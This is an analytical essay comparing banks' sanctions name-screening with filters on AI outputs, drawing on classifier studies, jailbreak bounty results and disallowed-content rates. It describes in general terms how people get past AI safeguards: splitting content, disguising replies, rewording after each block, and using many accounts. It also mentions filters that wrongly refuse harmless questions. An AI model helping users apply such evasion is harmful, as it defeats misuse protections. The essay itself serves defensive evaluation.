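Real tests often miss the same difficult items. If the first test also missed every item that the judge missed, recall would be 90% in the left column and 98% in the right. The left-hand design is also easier to evade, because a person has to fool only the easier of the two tests rather than both.

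Designers who want the lower cost of a cascade can recover some of the lost recall by making the cheap first test very sensitive. Innocent items that it flags only get a second look, though this gives the judge more work. If the first test costs c₁ per item, the judge costs c₂ per item, and the first test sends a share e of all items to the judge, the average cost per item is c₁ + e × c₂.

*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) examined the trade-off between computing power and misses in chatbot filters that start on ordinary processors. Widening the band of scores that count as uncertain sends more items to the model that needs more computing power and reduces misses. But tripling the width of the band barely changed accuracy on four of five test collections, where the lighter classifier's scores were already reliable.

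### The Federal Reserve study

Allen and Hatfield tested whether language models compare company names and addresses better than fuzzy matching does. They took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists and paired each with four strings, making 2,756 pairs. The four strings were an identical copy, an unrelated entry, a variant that should match and a near miss that shouldn't. For example, "Havin Bank Limited" should match "Havin Bank Ltd" but not "Haven Banking Co." They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help write the variants and near misses, which they reviewed in small batches. Eight other models, a larger and a smaller one from each of four developers, then scored every pair from 0 to 100.

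At match thresholds from 80 to 95, the larger models produced on average 92% fewer false positives than the best fuzzy method and detected 11% more true matches. The smaller models also detected 11% more true matches, with 80% fewer false positives. The 11% is a relative gain, so it would raise a recall of 80% to about 89%.

Simple text cleaning removed much of the language models' advantage in detection. On raw text, the models found 40% more true matches than the average fuzzy method. After Allen and Hatfield normalised the text, with rules for 54 common abbreviations, that lead fell to about 17%. The models' advantage in false positives hardly changed, because abbreviation rules don't help distinguish different banks with similar names, such as Havin and Haven.

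The language models were also much slower than the fuzzy methods. The fuzzy methods took 0.007 seconds to compare 400 pairs, while the larger language models took about 180 seconds on average. At that speed, a model would need more than six hours to compare one customer with the 50,000 or so names on the American list one at a time.

Allen and Hatfield therefore built a cascade with four rules:

- If the two strings are identical, it accepts the match.
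- If their fuzzy score is below 45, it rejects the match.
- If the score is above 98, it accepts the match.
- If the score is anywhere in between, a language model decides.

The cascade took about 99 seconds, 45% less than the language models alone, with nearly the same accuracy. Using the fastest of the larger models cut the time to 49 seconds.

Using two cutoffs also eases the problem that no single threshold could solve. On this cascade's fuzzy measure, QADDAFI and GADHAFI score about 71, and CORTEZ and CORTES score about 83. Both pairs would therefore go to the language model, though it would still need birth dates to judge whether the names in each pair refer to the same person.

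A bank's saving would probably be larger than 45%. Half of the pairs in the main test were identical or unrelated by design, whereas almost every pair of names in a bank's search is unrelated and a fuzzy score can dismiss it. The claim about accuracy is less secure, because the researchers chose the cutoffs of 45 and 98 by looking at how fuzzy scores related to outcomes and didn't test them on new data. Another collection might contain true matches that score below 45.

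The study also left out the hardest part of sanctions screening, personal names, because OFAC's lists contain many transliterated ones and the researchers considered phonetic similarity beyond their scope. The strings came from ten countries whose main languages use Latin letters, while the most common origin languages on OFAC's lists are Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi. The researchers counted a pair as a match because they had asked for one, but a real clerk might well type "Haven" for "Havin". The test also included no deliberate attempts to avoid a match. The results are good evidence that language models can interpret company suffixes and street addresses, but provide little evidence about recall for a person's name in another script.

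### What OpenSanctions Pairs adds

Smith and colleagues used real records, many with personal names and some with birth dates or identity numbers. Their dataset has 755,540 pairs covering over a million records from 45 jurisdictions. OpenSanctions' analysts judged about two-thirds of the pairs between 2021 and 2025. The other third were inferred automatically from those judgements and were all true matches, which raised every method's score.

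The table gives percentages for the rule-based program and three of the nine language models. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. A program that accepted every pair would have an F1 of 87, because most pairs were true matches.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | 84.46 | 99.42 | 91.33 |
| GPT-4o | 98.78 | 99.11 | 98.95 |
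| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 98.60 | 97.86 | 98.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.11 | 92.05 | 95.45 |

The DeepSeek model is small enough for a bank to run on its own computers, so the bank doesn't have to send customer data elsewhere. The model achieved its result after software improved the wording of its instructions.

These three language models scored higher than the rules because they rejected wrong pairs that the rules accepted. Wrongly accepted pairs made up 14.1% of the test for the rules and 0.9% for GPT-4o. None of the models found more true matches than the rules did. These results suit a cascade in which loose rules propose matches and a language model rejects the false ones. But a newer model isn't always better. Claude Opus 4.5 rejected about 8% of the true matches, far more than the older GPT-4o.

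The language models' mistakes were mostly rejections of true matches in which the names were in different scripts, or a date or identity number was off by one digit. The instruction to look for conflicts between the records may have contributed to the second kind of mistake.

The rules' 99.4% recall applies only to pairs that passed an earlier indexing step, not to the whole search. Before anyone judged a pair, the index had discarded records that shared no fragment of a name, passport number, phone number or similar detail. Some of the discarded pairs could have been records of the same person, but the test didn't count them as misses for any method. In the product formula, the table provides an estimate of r₂, but r₁ remains unknown.

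OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* describes the cascade that the organisation now uses to merge duplicate records in its own database. Name matching proposes a pair of records, one language model reviews it as an analyst would, and another looks for reasons to distrust the first model's decision. If the two models disagree, a person decides. One proposed pair, which scored 0.97 on structured data, described deputy members of the municipal councils of Schlins and Schruns. A language model correctly rejected it because these are two different Austrian villages. But models have also had trouble allowing for a defence minister later becoming prime minister.

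### Trained classifiers for AI outputs

AI developers often start their cascades with a trained model rather than a word list. According to *Exstill* (2026), OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to decide which content its slower Safety Reasoner should assess, and sometimes runs the slower check separately so users don't have to wait. OpenAI's first test for biology checks only whether the content is about biology.

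Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced its first system, which had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's reply. Developers trained both on artificial examples generated from a written "constitution" of allowed and forbidden content. For example, the rules permitted help with college chemistry homework but not with making banned chemicals. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompting strategies for getting past a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%. It also increased computing power use by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

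Because the two classifiers worked separately, users could sometimes get past both by splitting forbidden content into harmless-looking pieces or getting the model to disguise its reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the prompt, because a disguised reply is easier to recognise beside the request that explains it. This version caught more forbidden content but needed 50% more compute, so the researchers turned to cascades.

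In the first design, a smaller exchange classifier screened all traffic and passed 10% of it to the main one. The smaller classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange, so the pair used roughly 0.33 + 0.10, or 43%, of the compute the main classifier would use alone. The smaller classifier accounted for 77% of the pair's compute, so large further savings required a first test that used less.

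The first test was a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of numbers that the chatbot's model has already produced while writing. In the researchers' worked example, a probe needs about 21,000 times less computation for each word or piece of a word than a small separate language model. The probe also makes different mistakes from the separate classifier. In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% to the classifier, and whether the system refuses depends on a weighted average of both scores.

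| System | Relative computing cost | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 18.71 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 8.85 | 0.038% |
| Small, then larger exchange classifier | 27.8 | 8.78 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 5.05 | 0.050% |

The final system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.0. During a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, it would have refused one query in 2,000, or about one in 110 of those the probe escalated. Reviewers confirm a similar share of a bank's alerts, but in this system a second model clears the false alerts within the conversation.

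Anthropic describes the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% improvement. Much of the fall seems to come from changes other than the new design, since the researchers' own version of the older system, with new thresholds, refused only 0.073%. The 0.05% includes any harmful queries the system correctly refused, so the false positive rate can't be much higher.

### How well they hold against determined users

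Unlike the banking tests, Anthropic's figures on jailbreaks come from people who were trying to get past the filter. Participants in a bounty programme tried to make the model answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as serious if it produced sufficiently detailed answers to more than five. Participants made roughly 198,000 attempts on the final system over about 1,736 hours and found one serious jailbreak, but none that worked on all eight questions.

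One success is too few to rank the final system confidently. If it had the same true rate as the cascade with two exchange classifiers, 198,000 attempts would produce about 1.7 serious jailbreaks on average, with a 48% chance of one or none. Even at the oldest design's rate, that chance would be about 12%. Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts outside the bounty programme found jailbreaks against the cascade with two exchange classifiers that worked across the questions, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

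Getting past the filters can also make the answers worse. When the researchers disguised difficult science questions in two ways, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one disguise and to 32% with the other. The gap between the two results suggests, however, that people could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

Later models needed filters for a wider range of subjects, and those filters stopped more harmless work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced that a weaker model would answer flagged queries to Fable 5, which is less drastic than refusing them. The safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions and sometimes caught harmless requests. That figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 0.05%, which is a rate per query, because a session can contain many queries. At the earlier rate, a session of 20 queries would have about a 1% chance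 of triggering the filter.

Anthropic then tightened some filters and loosened others. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in July Anthropic added a classifier that blocked, in over 99% of cases, a jailbreak technique that had led to US export controls. This figure measures recall against one known technique, much like a bank's recall for an alias already on its list. In August Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, but also reported that the cyber classifiers would still block some benign uses because the more capable model needed a wider safety margin.

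By November, filters were limiting what Anthropic could release. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same model and that Fable's safeguards allow the company to offer it to everyone. Organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical work can apply for Mythos. On 30 November, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

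### What is left for the string rule

Banks should still use string matching first, because they have to search tens of thousands of names for every customer and a language model is too slow to make all those comparisons. String matching should find the candidates, and the model should then clear the false ones. This lets a bank set a much lower match threshold than it could if staff had to read every alert. Aliases and spelling rules remain important, because even a better model can't recover a name that string matching missed. For instant payments, a language model may be too slow even if it checks only the few uncertain cases, so banks will probably use language models first for checking new customers.

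A word list is a poor first test for AI outputs when the aim is to block a meaning rather than particular words. Suppose a classifier catches 98% of the forbidden replies it sees, but it sees only the replies that a word list flags. If users avoid the listed words and the list flags only 20% of forbidden replies, overall recall is 19.6%, whereas it would be 98% without the list. A probe or small classifier can do the first check more safely, and a probe takes so little computation that the word list's speed is hardly an advantage. A probe needs access to the model's internal numbers, which companies that rent a model through a programming interface usually don't have, but they can run a small separate classifier instead.

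The string rule works better when it runs in parallel with the classifier and can block an output on its own. It can then stop passwords, card numbers and codenames that the classifier might miss, and anyone who evades the rule still has to get past the classifier. Because the rule's false positives add to the classifier's, its list of strings should be short and specific.

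## Does the comparison hold? The argument premise by premise

A bank's name screen and a chatbot's word list have enough in common to suggest an argument:

1. Sanctions screening and lexical filters both compare text with a list.
2. Only a tiny share of the text they check is forbidden.
3. Both miss many variants of the strings on the list.
4. People who want to get past a filter choose variants that it misses.
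5. So a lexical filter on an AI system's outputs will miss most motivated evaders, and most of the people it stops will be innocent.

The conclusion's two claims rest on different premises. Whether evaders get through depends on the variants of listed terms and who chooses them, while whether the filter mostly stops innocent people depends on how rare forbidden text is. If half the replies on a service were forbidden, a word list could miss every evader, and most of the people it did stop might still have been stopped correctly.

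### What is on the list

AI companies use lists for only part of their filtering. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) names blocklists, classifiers, reasoning models and hash matching among its detection tools. Hash matching recognises copies of known files by a short code computed from each one. The argument applies only where a word list alone decides the outcome. If a classifier also checks the reply, Anthropic's tests with paid attackers are better evidence than evidence from any bank.

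The two kinds of list also differ in that a sanctions entry stands for one party, while the words on a chatbot's list usually stand for a subject, such as self-harm. Daniel Orlov's birth date settles whether an alert for him is correct. No document can establish whether a reply about grief counts as being about self-harm, and two careful reviewers could read the whole reply and disagree.

Some lists used to filter AI systems do contain specific items. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports of child sexual abuse and exploitation to the American clearing house for such reports in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Hash matching against known material produced 12,614 of these, or 84%, and a classifier that looks for new material produced 2,018. OpenAI (2025) uses blocklists from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, for the same purpose. Anthropic's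 *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes blocking by web address in the search service that Claude uses. Somebody has already examined each item on these lists, as officials have for each name on a sanctions list. The companies' publications count only what the tools found, so they don't show recall.

Matching names is therefore easier for a string rule than filtering AI outputs, because the targets are finite, spelling conventions limit the variants, and outside facts can confirm or dismiss a match. But a classifier, unlike a word list, can read meaning, and this gives it one advantage over a bank. A payment works just as well with the name taken out, which is why American banks stopped none of Credit Suisse's 68 cover payments. Someone who wants forbidden instructions has to be able to understand the reply, so the content must be there in some form, and disguising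 it tends to make the answer worse.

### When content can't settle the matter

Identity matters for some AI requests too. A company may pay a security tester to break into its own systems, and the tester needs much the same help as a criminal. Anthropic writes that whether such requests are legitimate or harmful depends on "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". It decided that Fable 5 should block them until Anthropic had better ways to limit access to people it trusted. It has since set up a Cyber Verification Program with three tiers of access, which adjusts the safeguards for security professionals who apply.

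This brings AI filtering closer to banking, but most AI companies know far less about their customers than banks do. On 12 June 2026 the US government imposed export controls that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Fable 5 came back on 1 July. A bank given a similar order could have checked the identity documents it already held.

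### How rare forbidden replies are

The best published figures on the base rate come from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) sampled about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4 from two weeks in March 2026. A second model judged whether the last reply in each contained any of 11 kinds of disallowed content. Sexual content was the most common, at 110.2 replies per 100,000, and unsafe help with self-harm was the least common, at 3.7. The 11 rates add up to about 311 per 100,000, or 0.31%. The true total may be lower because one reply can be counted in two categories.

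Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, explain that OpenAI measured these rates with all its safeguards running. The rates therefore describe what remained after the model had refused and the filters had acted, not the share of users who ask for something forbidden. The sample also leaves out business customers, developers' direct access, temporary chats and people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Someone planning misuse might well prefer one of these options.

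Even so, 0.31% is more than two thousand times the rate at which the UAE central bank found listed people among bank customers. The comparison is rough, since one rate is for replies and the other is for people, but the difference matters for precision. The table applies the hypothetical bank screen from earlier (90% recall and a 0.5% false positive rate) to four base rates.

| What the filter looks for | Forbidden items per 100,000 | Precision | Innocent items stopped per forbidden one |
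|---|---|---|---|
| Listed bank customers (invented example) | 1 | 0.18% | 556 |
| Extremist content in ChatGPT replies | 4.6 | 0.8% | 121 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 2.8% | 35 |
| All 11 kinds of disallowed content | 311 | 36% | 1.8 |

The rarity premise therefore holds for a filter with a narrow target but is weaker for one with a broad target. A crude word list will do worse than the figures in the table. At a false positive rate of 5%, precision for all 11 kinds together falls from 36% to about 5%.

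Measuring such low error rates takes a large test. *SITO* (2026) examined a commercial text-safety service, which missed about one in nine harmful English texts. In each of three categories, it flagged none of the 115 to 118 harmless texts. Samples that small can't rule out a false positive rate of 3.2%, at which only one flag in five would be correct. The harmless texts were written to resemble harmful ones, so ordinary traffic should cause fewer false positives.

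Forbidden content isn't rare on every service. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) studied people's dialogues with companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner. OpenAI's moderation tool gave 26.78% of the dialogues a score that the study counts as extremely harmful, and users usually introduced the harmful content. The share of individual replies that are harmful could be lower, since a dialogue contains many replies. A high score also doesn't always mean a breach of the operator's rules, because some companion services allow sexual role play. But if a service did forbid a quarter of what it produced, most of the people its filter stopped would not be innocent.

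Unlike a bank, an AI developer partly controls the base rate, because a model trained to refuse more requests produces fewer forbidden replies. A new model can also raise the rate by accident. Williams and colleagues report that hateful content rose from 17.8 to 39.0 replies per 100,000 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. A word list's precision could therefore rise or fall when the developer replaces the model, even if the list stays the same.

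### Variants, and the people who choose them

Altered spellings make a bank's screening miss more sanctioned names, and prose can vary far more than a name can. But this variation lowers a filter's recall only when people use it, as the biology word list showed by achieving 98% recall on scientific papers.

The premise about variants therefore depends on the one about evaders. Many people who ask a chatbot for something forbidden probably make no effort to hide it. Let s be the share of forbidden replies that go to motivated evaders. If the filter catches a share r₀ of the others and r₁ of the evaders', then:

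Overall recall = (1 − s) × r₀ + s × r₁

Suppose evaders account for 20% of the replies a filter should catch, and the filter catches 20% of theirs and 98% of the rest. Overall recall is then 82%, and an operator could be satisfied with that figure while four in five of the evaders' replies got through. The evaders' share is very hard to measure, because an evader who succeeds leaves no flag to count.

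There is better evidence that such people exist and keep trying. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that sophisticated groups continually test its safeguards, though it notes that its cases aren't typical misuse. In one case, a Russian espionage operation used AI agents to watch whether antivirus products recognised its malicious software and, when one did, to rebuild the software until it no longer triggered detection. Antivirus products aren't chatbot filters, but the contest was similar because a fixed rule faced someone who could see the result and try again. Anthropic concludes that capable attackers can now, at least in theory, get past traditional detections faster than defenders can write them.

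### Ten attempts at the same filter

A failed attempt can cost a listed person the money, but a chatbot user can reword a request at almost no cost. If each attempt has the same chance p of getting through, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
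| 10% | 65% | 88% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 10% |

A filter that catches 90% of attempts would be respectable by the standard of the banks' tests, but it would miss at least one attempt from 65% of people who try ten times. To lower that share to 10%, it would have to catch about 99% of attempts.

Independence is a convenient assumption that real attempts violate in both directions. A classifier that recognises a subject may block it however the user words the request. Suppose that each attempt has a 20% chance of success for half of all requests, while no wording works for the other half. The average chance on a first attempt is still 10%, but only 45% of requests succeed at least once in ten attempts, and further attempts cannot raise that share above 50%.

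Feedback, by contrast, makes repeated attempts more likely to succeed. If the chance of success starts at 10% and rises by five percentage points after each failure, because the user learns something from every block, there is a 98% chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. A word list is especially exposed to this learning because it applies the same rule every time, and what a user learns from one block still holds for the next attempt. After a success, the user can also reuse the wording or share it.

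In Anthropic's bounty programme, participants were persistent and successful jailbreaks were rare. Cunningham and colleagues report that participants found four jailbreaks against the oldest of its classifier systems that answered all eight test questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Participants said these took 27 hours on average. The only such jailbreak against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. These long searches could reflect participants learning as they went or the time it takes to find something rare by luck, and the hours don't show which effect was stronger.

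### Limits, bans and logs

An operator can make retrying harder, but how much this helps depends on the filter. At a constant rate of 8.78 serious jailbreaks per million attempts, the figure for one of Anthropic's cascades, a user would need about 79,000 attempts for an even chance of finding one. With a limit of 100 attempts a day, that would take more than two years. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, even with a limit of five a day the user has a 41% chance of succeeding on the first day and a 93% chance by the end of the fifth.

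Bans work in a similar way. If the operator closes an account after five blocked attempts, a user with a 10% chance of success per attempt has a 41% chance of getting through before losing the account. With two accounts the chance is 65%, and with four it is 88%. OpenAI therefore bans a user's other accounts as well and tries to detect new ones. But an organised group can get accounts in bulk. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, about 670 per account. The laboratories wanted Claude's answers as training data and weren't necessarily after forbidden content, but with that many accounts, a ban would have been a small setback.

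Users banned by one AI company can also move to another company's model, as de Mello Barreto (2025) points out in *Balancing Safety and Privacy* when arguing for a central reporting system. But a sanctions list binds every bank under the issuing government's authority, so a person turned away by one bank faces the same list at the next.

Staff can use logs to find a wording that got past the filter and block it for the next person, but they can't take back the answer already given.

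Operators could also withhold the feedback. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with hidden safeguards on requests about developing frontier AI models, so users couldn't tell when they had triggered one. In a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison, the company explained that visible safeguards have to be robust because people can probe them, whereas it could aim hidden ones more narrowly and release them sooner with few false positives. It then called this "the wrong tradeoff" and made the safeguards visible. Banks also keep their thresholds secret to prevent probing, but a customer whose payment doesn't arrive knows that something is wrong, while someone who gets a quietly weakened answer has no such sign and so no reason to complain.

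Sanctions screening may be getting easier to evade, which would bring it closer in difficulty to evading an AI output filter. *Beware the Robots*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, warns that generative AI can produce convincing and consistent sets of false shipping documents. But even with better forgeries, a scheme like Aiotec's needs accomplices who might talk, and a failed attempt can still harm the people behind it.

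### Blocks that nobody reviews

Bank staff normally review screening alerts, but when a word list blocks an AI's reply, usually the user gets a refusal and no one reviews it. In June 2026 a journalist asked Fable 5 "What is protein?", and the safeguards passed the question to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Fable 5 later answered the question normally. The error came from a classifier, and most people who run into one can't publicize it as a journalist can.

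One can reply that such mistakes matter less than a bank's, because a frozen salary can mean missed rent, while a person whose question is refused usually loses a minute and has to try again. On this view, a chatbot operator can reasonably accept many more false positives than a bank can. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knows are probably harmless, and it made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

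The reply is fair for a single refusal, but less so for a nurse or a security engineer whose ordinary work keeps triggering the filter. Also, unlike a bank, a chatbot operator that never reviews its blocks doesn't know what share of them were correct, so it can't judge whether an entry on its list does more harm than good.

AI companies have people review some decisions about accounts. At OpenAI, trained staff look at flagged accounts and conversations in context, and can dismiss a flag as low risk. They decide whether a user has broken the rules or may be dangerous, which is a different task from releasing a harmless reply while the user waits. Banned users can appeal. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans.

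About one appeal in nine therefore succeeded. If everyone Anthropic wrongly banned appealed and won, only 0.4% of the bans were mistakes. If the bans nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 1.2 million were mistakes. The true figure is probably in between, since wrongly banned people have more reason to appeal but many won't bother. The bans also cover offences unrelated to harmful content, such as using Claude from an unsupported country. There is even less evidence about how often single refusals are mistakes.

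### Liability, testing and prosecution

Banks screen under three pressures: they can be penalized for an innocent mistake, supervisors test their systems, and prosecutors pursue people who deliberately evade sanctions. The laws that apply to AI companies in late 2026 only partly create the same pressures.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to run adversarial tests on them and report serious incidents. From August 2026, the European Commission can fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the breach must be intentional or negligent, so one forbidden reply doesn't create liability the way one forbidden payment does. Under a separate law, the Digital Services Act, Anthropic publishes reports on content moderation and complaint handling for some features of its chatbot.

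California's frontier AI law, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. It allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer breaks its own framework, but sets no standard for how well a filter must work. An earlier California bill would have required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, as de Mello Barreto recounts, but the governor vetoed it.

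China comes closest to the banking model. Its 2023 rules on generative AI hold providers responsible for the content their services produce, and require them to stop illegal output, restrict or suspend users who break the law with the service, and report those users. China's technical standards also set numerical limits, which banking regulators avoid.

None of these laws makes it a crime merely to get past a chatbot's filter. Someone who uses the answer to commit a crime can be prosecuted for that crime, and OpenAI refers users to the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. The usual punishment for the evasion itself is losing the account, whereas a bank employee who strips a name from a payment message risks prison.

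Governments can still act forcefully without such laws. The United States imposed export controls in June 2026 after a report that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. It now proposes that companies grade jailbreaks by how much they add to what an attacker could already do, how many tasks they work on, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing would get the lowest grade. Sanctions law has no such exemption, and a payment to a listed person is a breach even if other banks would have made it. Anthropic has an interest in a scale that would give its own lapse a low grade, but the principle is sensible if the aim is to prevent harm.

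AI companies are ahead of banks in testing their filters for weak points. Anthropic invites outsiders to look for them, which isn't part of supervisors' seeded tests of banks. Researchers at the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation have also tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June changes.

An earlier banking law suggests that rules may not be enough without enforcement. Egan and Heim write in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) that American regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and that few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Customers also became more evasive, which supports the premise that people adapt once a filter is enforced.

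### Others who have compared banks with AI companies

Egan and Heim propose that companies renting out the computing power needed to train advanced AI should check who their customers are, as banks do. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, explains this proposal and a second one, under which AI companies would similarly check their users. ACFCS, an association of financial crime specialists, wants technology companies in general to adopt the Bank Secrecy Act's methods, because banks see a crime only once money moves.

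De Mello Barreto gives the most detailed comparison. The Bank Secrecy Act required banks to keep records of customers and transactions and to report transactions above set amounts. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1974, partly because the government still needed legal process to see the records and the duties covered only specific kinds of transaction. De Mello Barreto suggests that a law on AI misuse could have the same structure, and prefers this to a duty only to report, which might tempt companies to stop looking for misuse. But chatbot conversations can reveal intimate thoughts that bank records rarely do, so American courts might demand stronger protection for the conversations. One possible safeguard is to limit automated scanning to "pre-defined indicators of catastrophic risks".

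These comparisons concern customers' identities, record-keeping and reporting, not how well a word list works. Allen and Hatfield instead use language models to screen names. How well word lists work still matters for de Mello Barreto's proposal. If its predefined indicators were words, the people most worth catching would be the most likely to avoid them, and the records would mostly concern students, novelists and worried parents.

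### What the surviving premises allow

Suppose an operator relies only on a word list to block a meaning rather than a particular string, and users can see when they are blocked and easily try again. The list will then probably fail to stop most people who are determined to get past it, even if it scores well on text from people who aren't trying to. This half of the conclusion doesn't depend on forbidden replies being rare.

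The other half of the conclusion, that most blocked replies are innocent, also holds if forbidden replies are rare and the list flags more harmless replies than forbidden ones. For help with violent wrongdoing in ChatGPT, this would happen if the list wrongly blocked more than about one in 6,300 harmless replies, even if it caught every forbidden one. On a service where a quarter of the content is forbidden, a much cruder list could still block mostly forbidden replies, while determined users continued to get past it.
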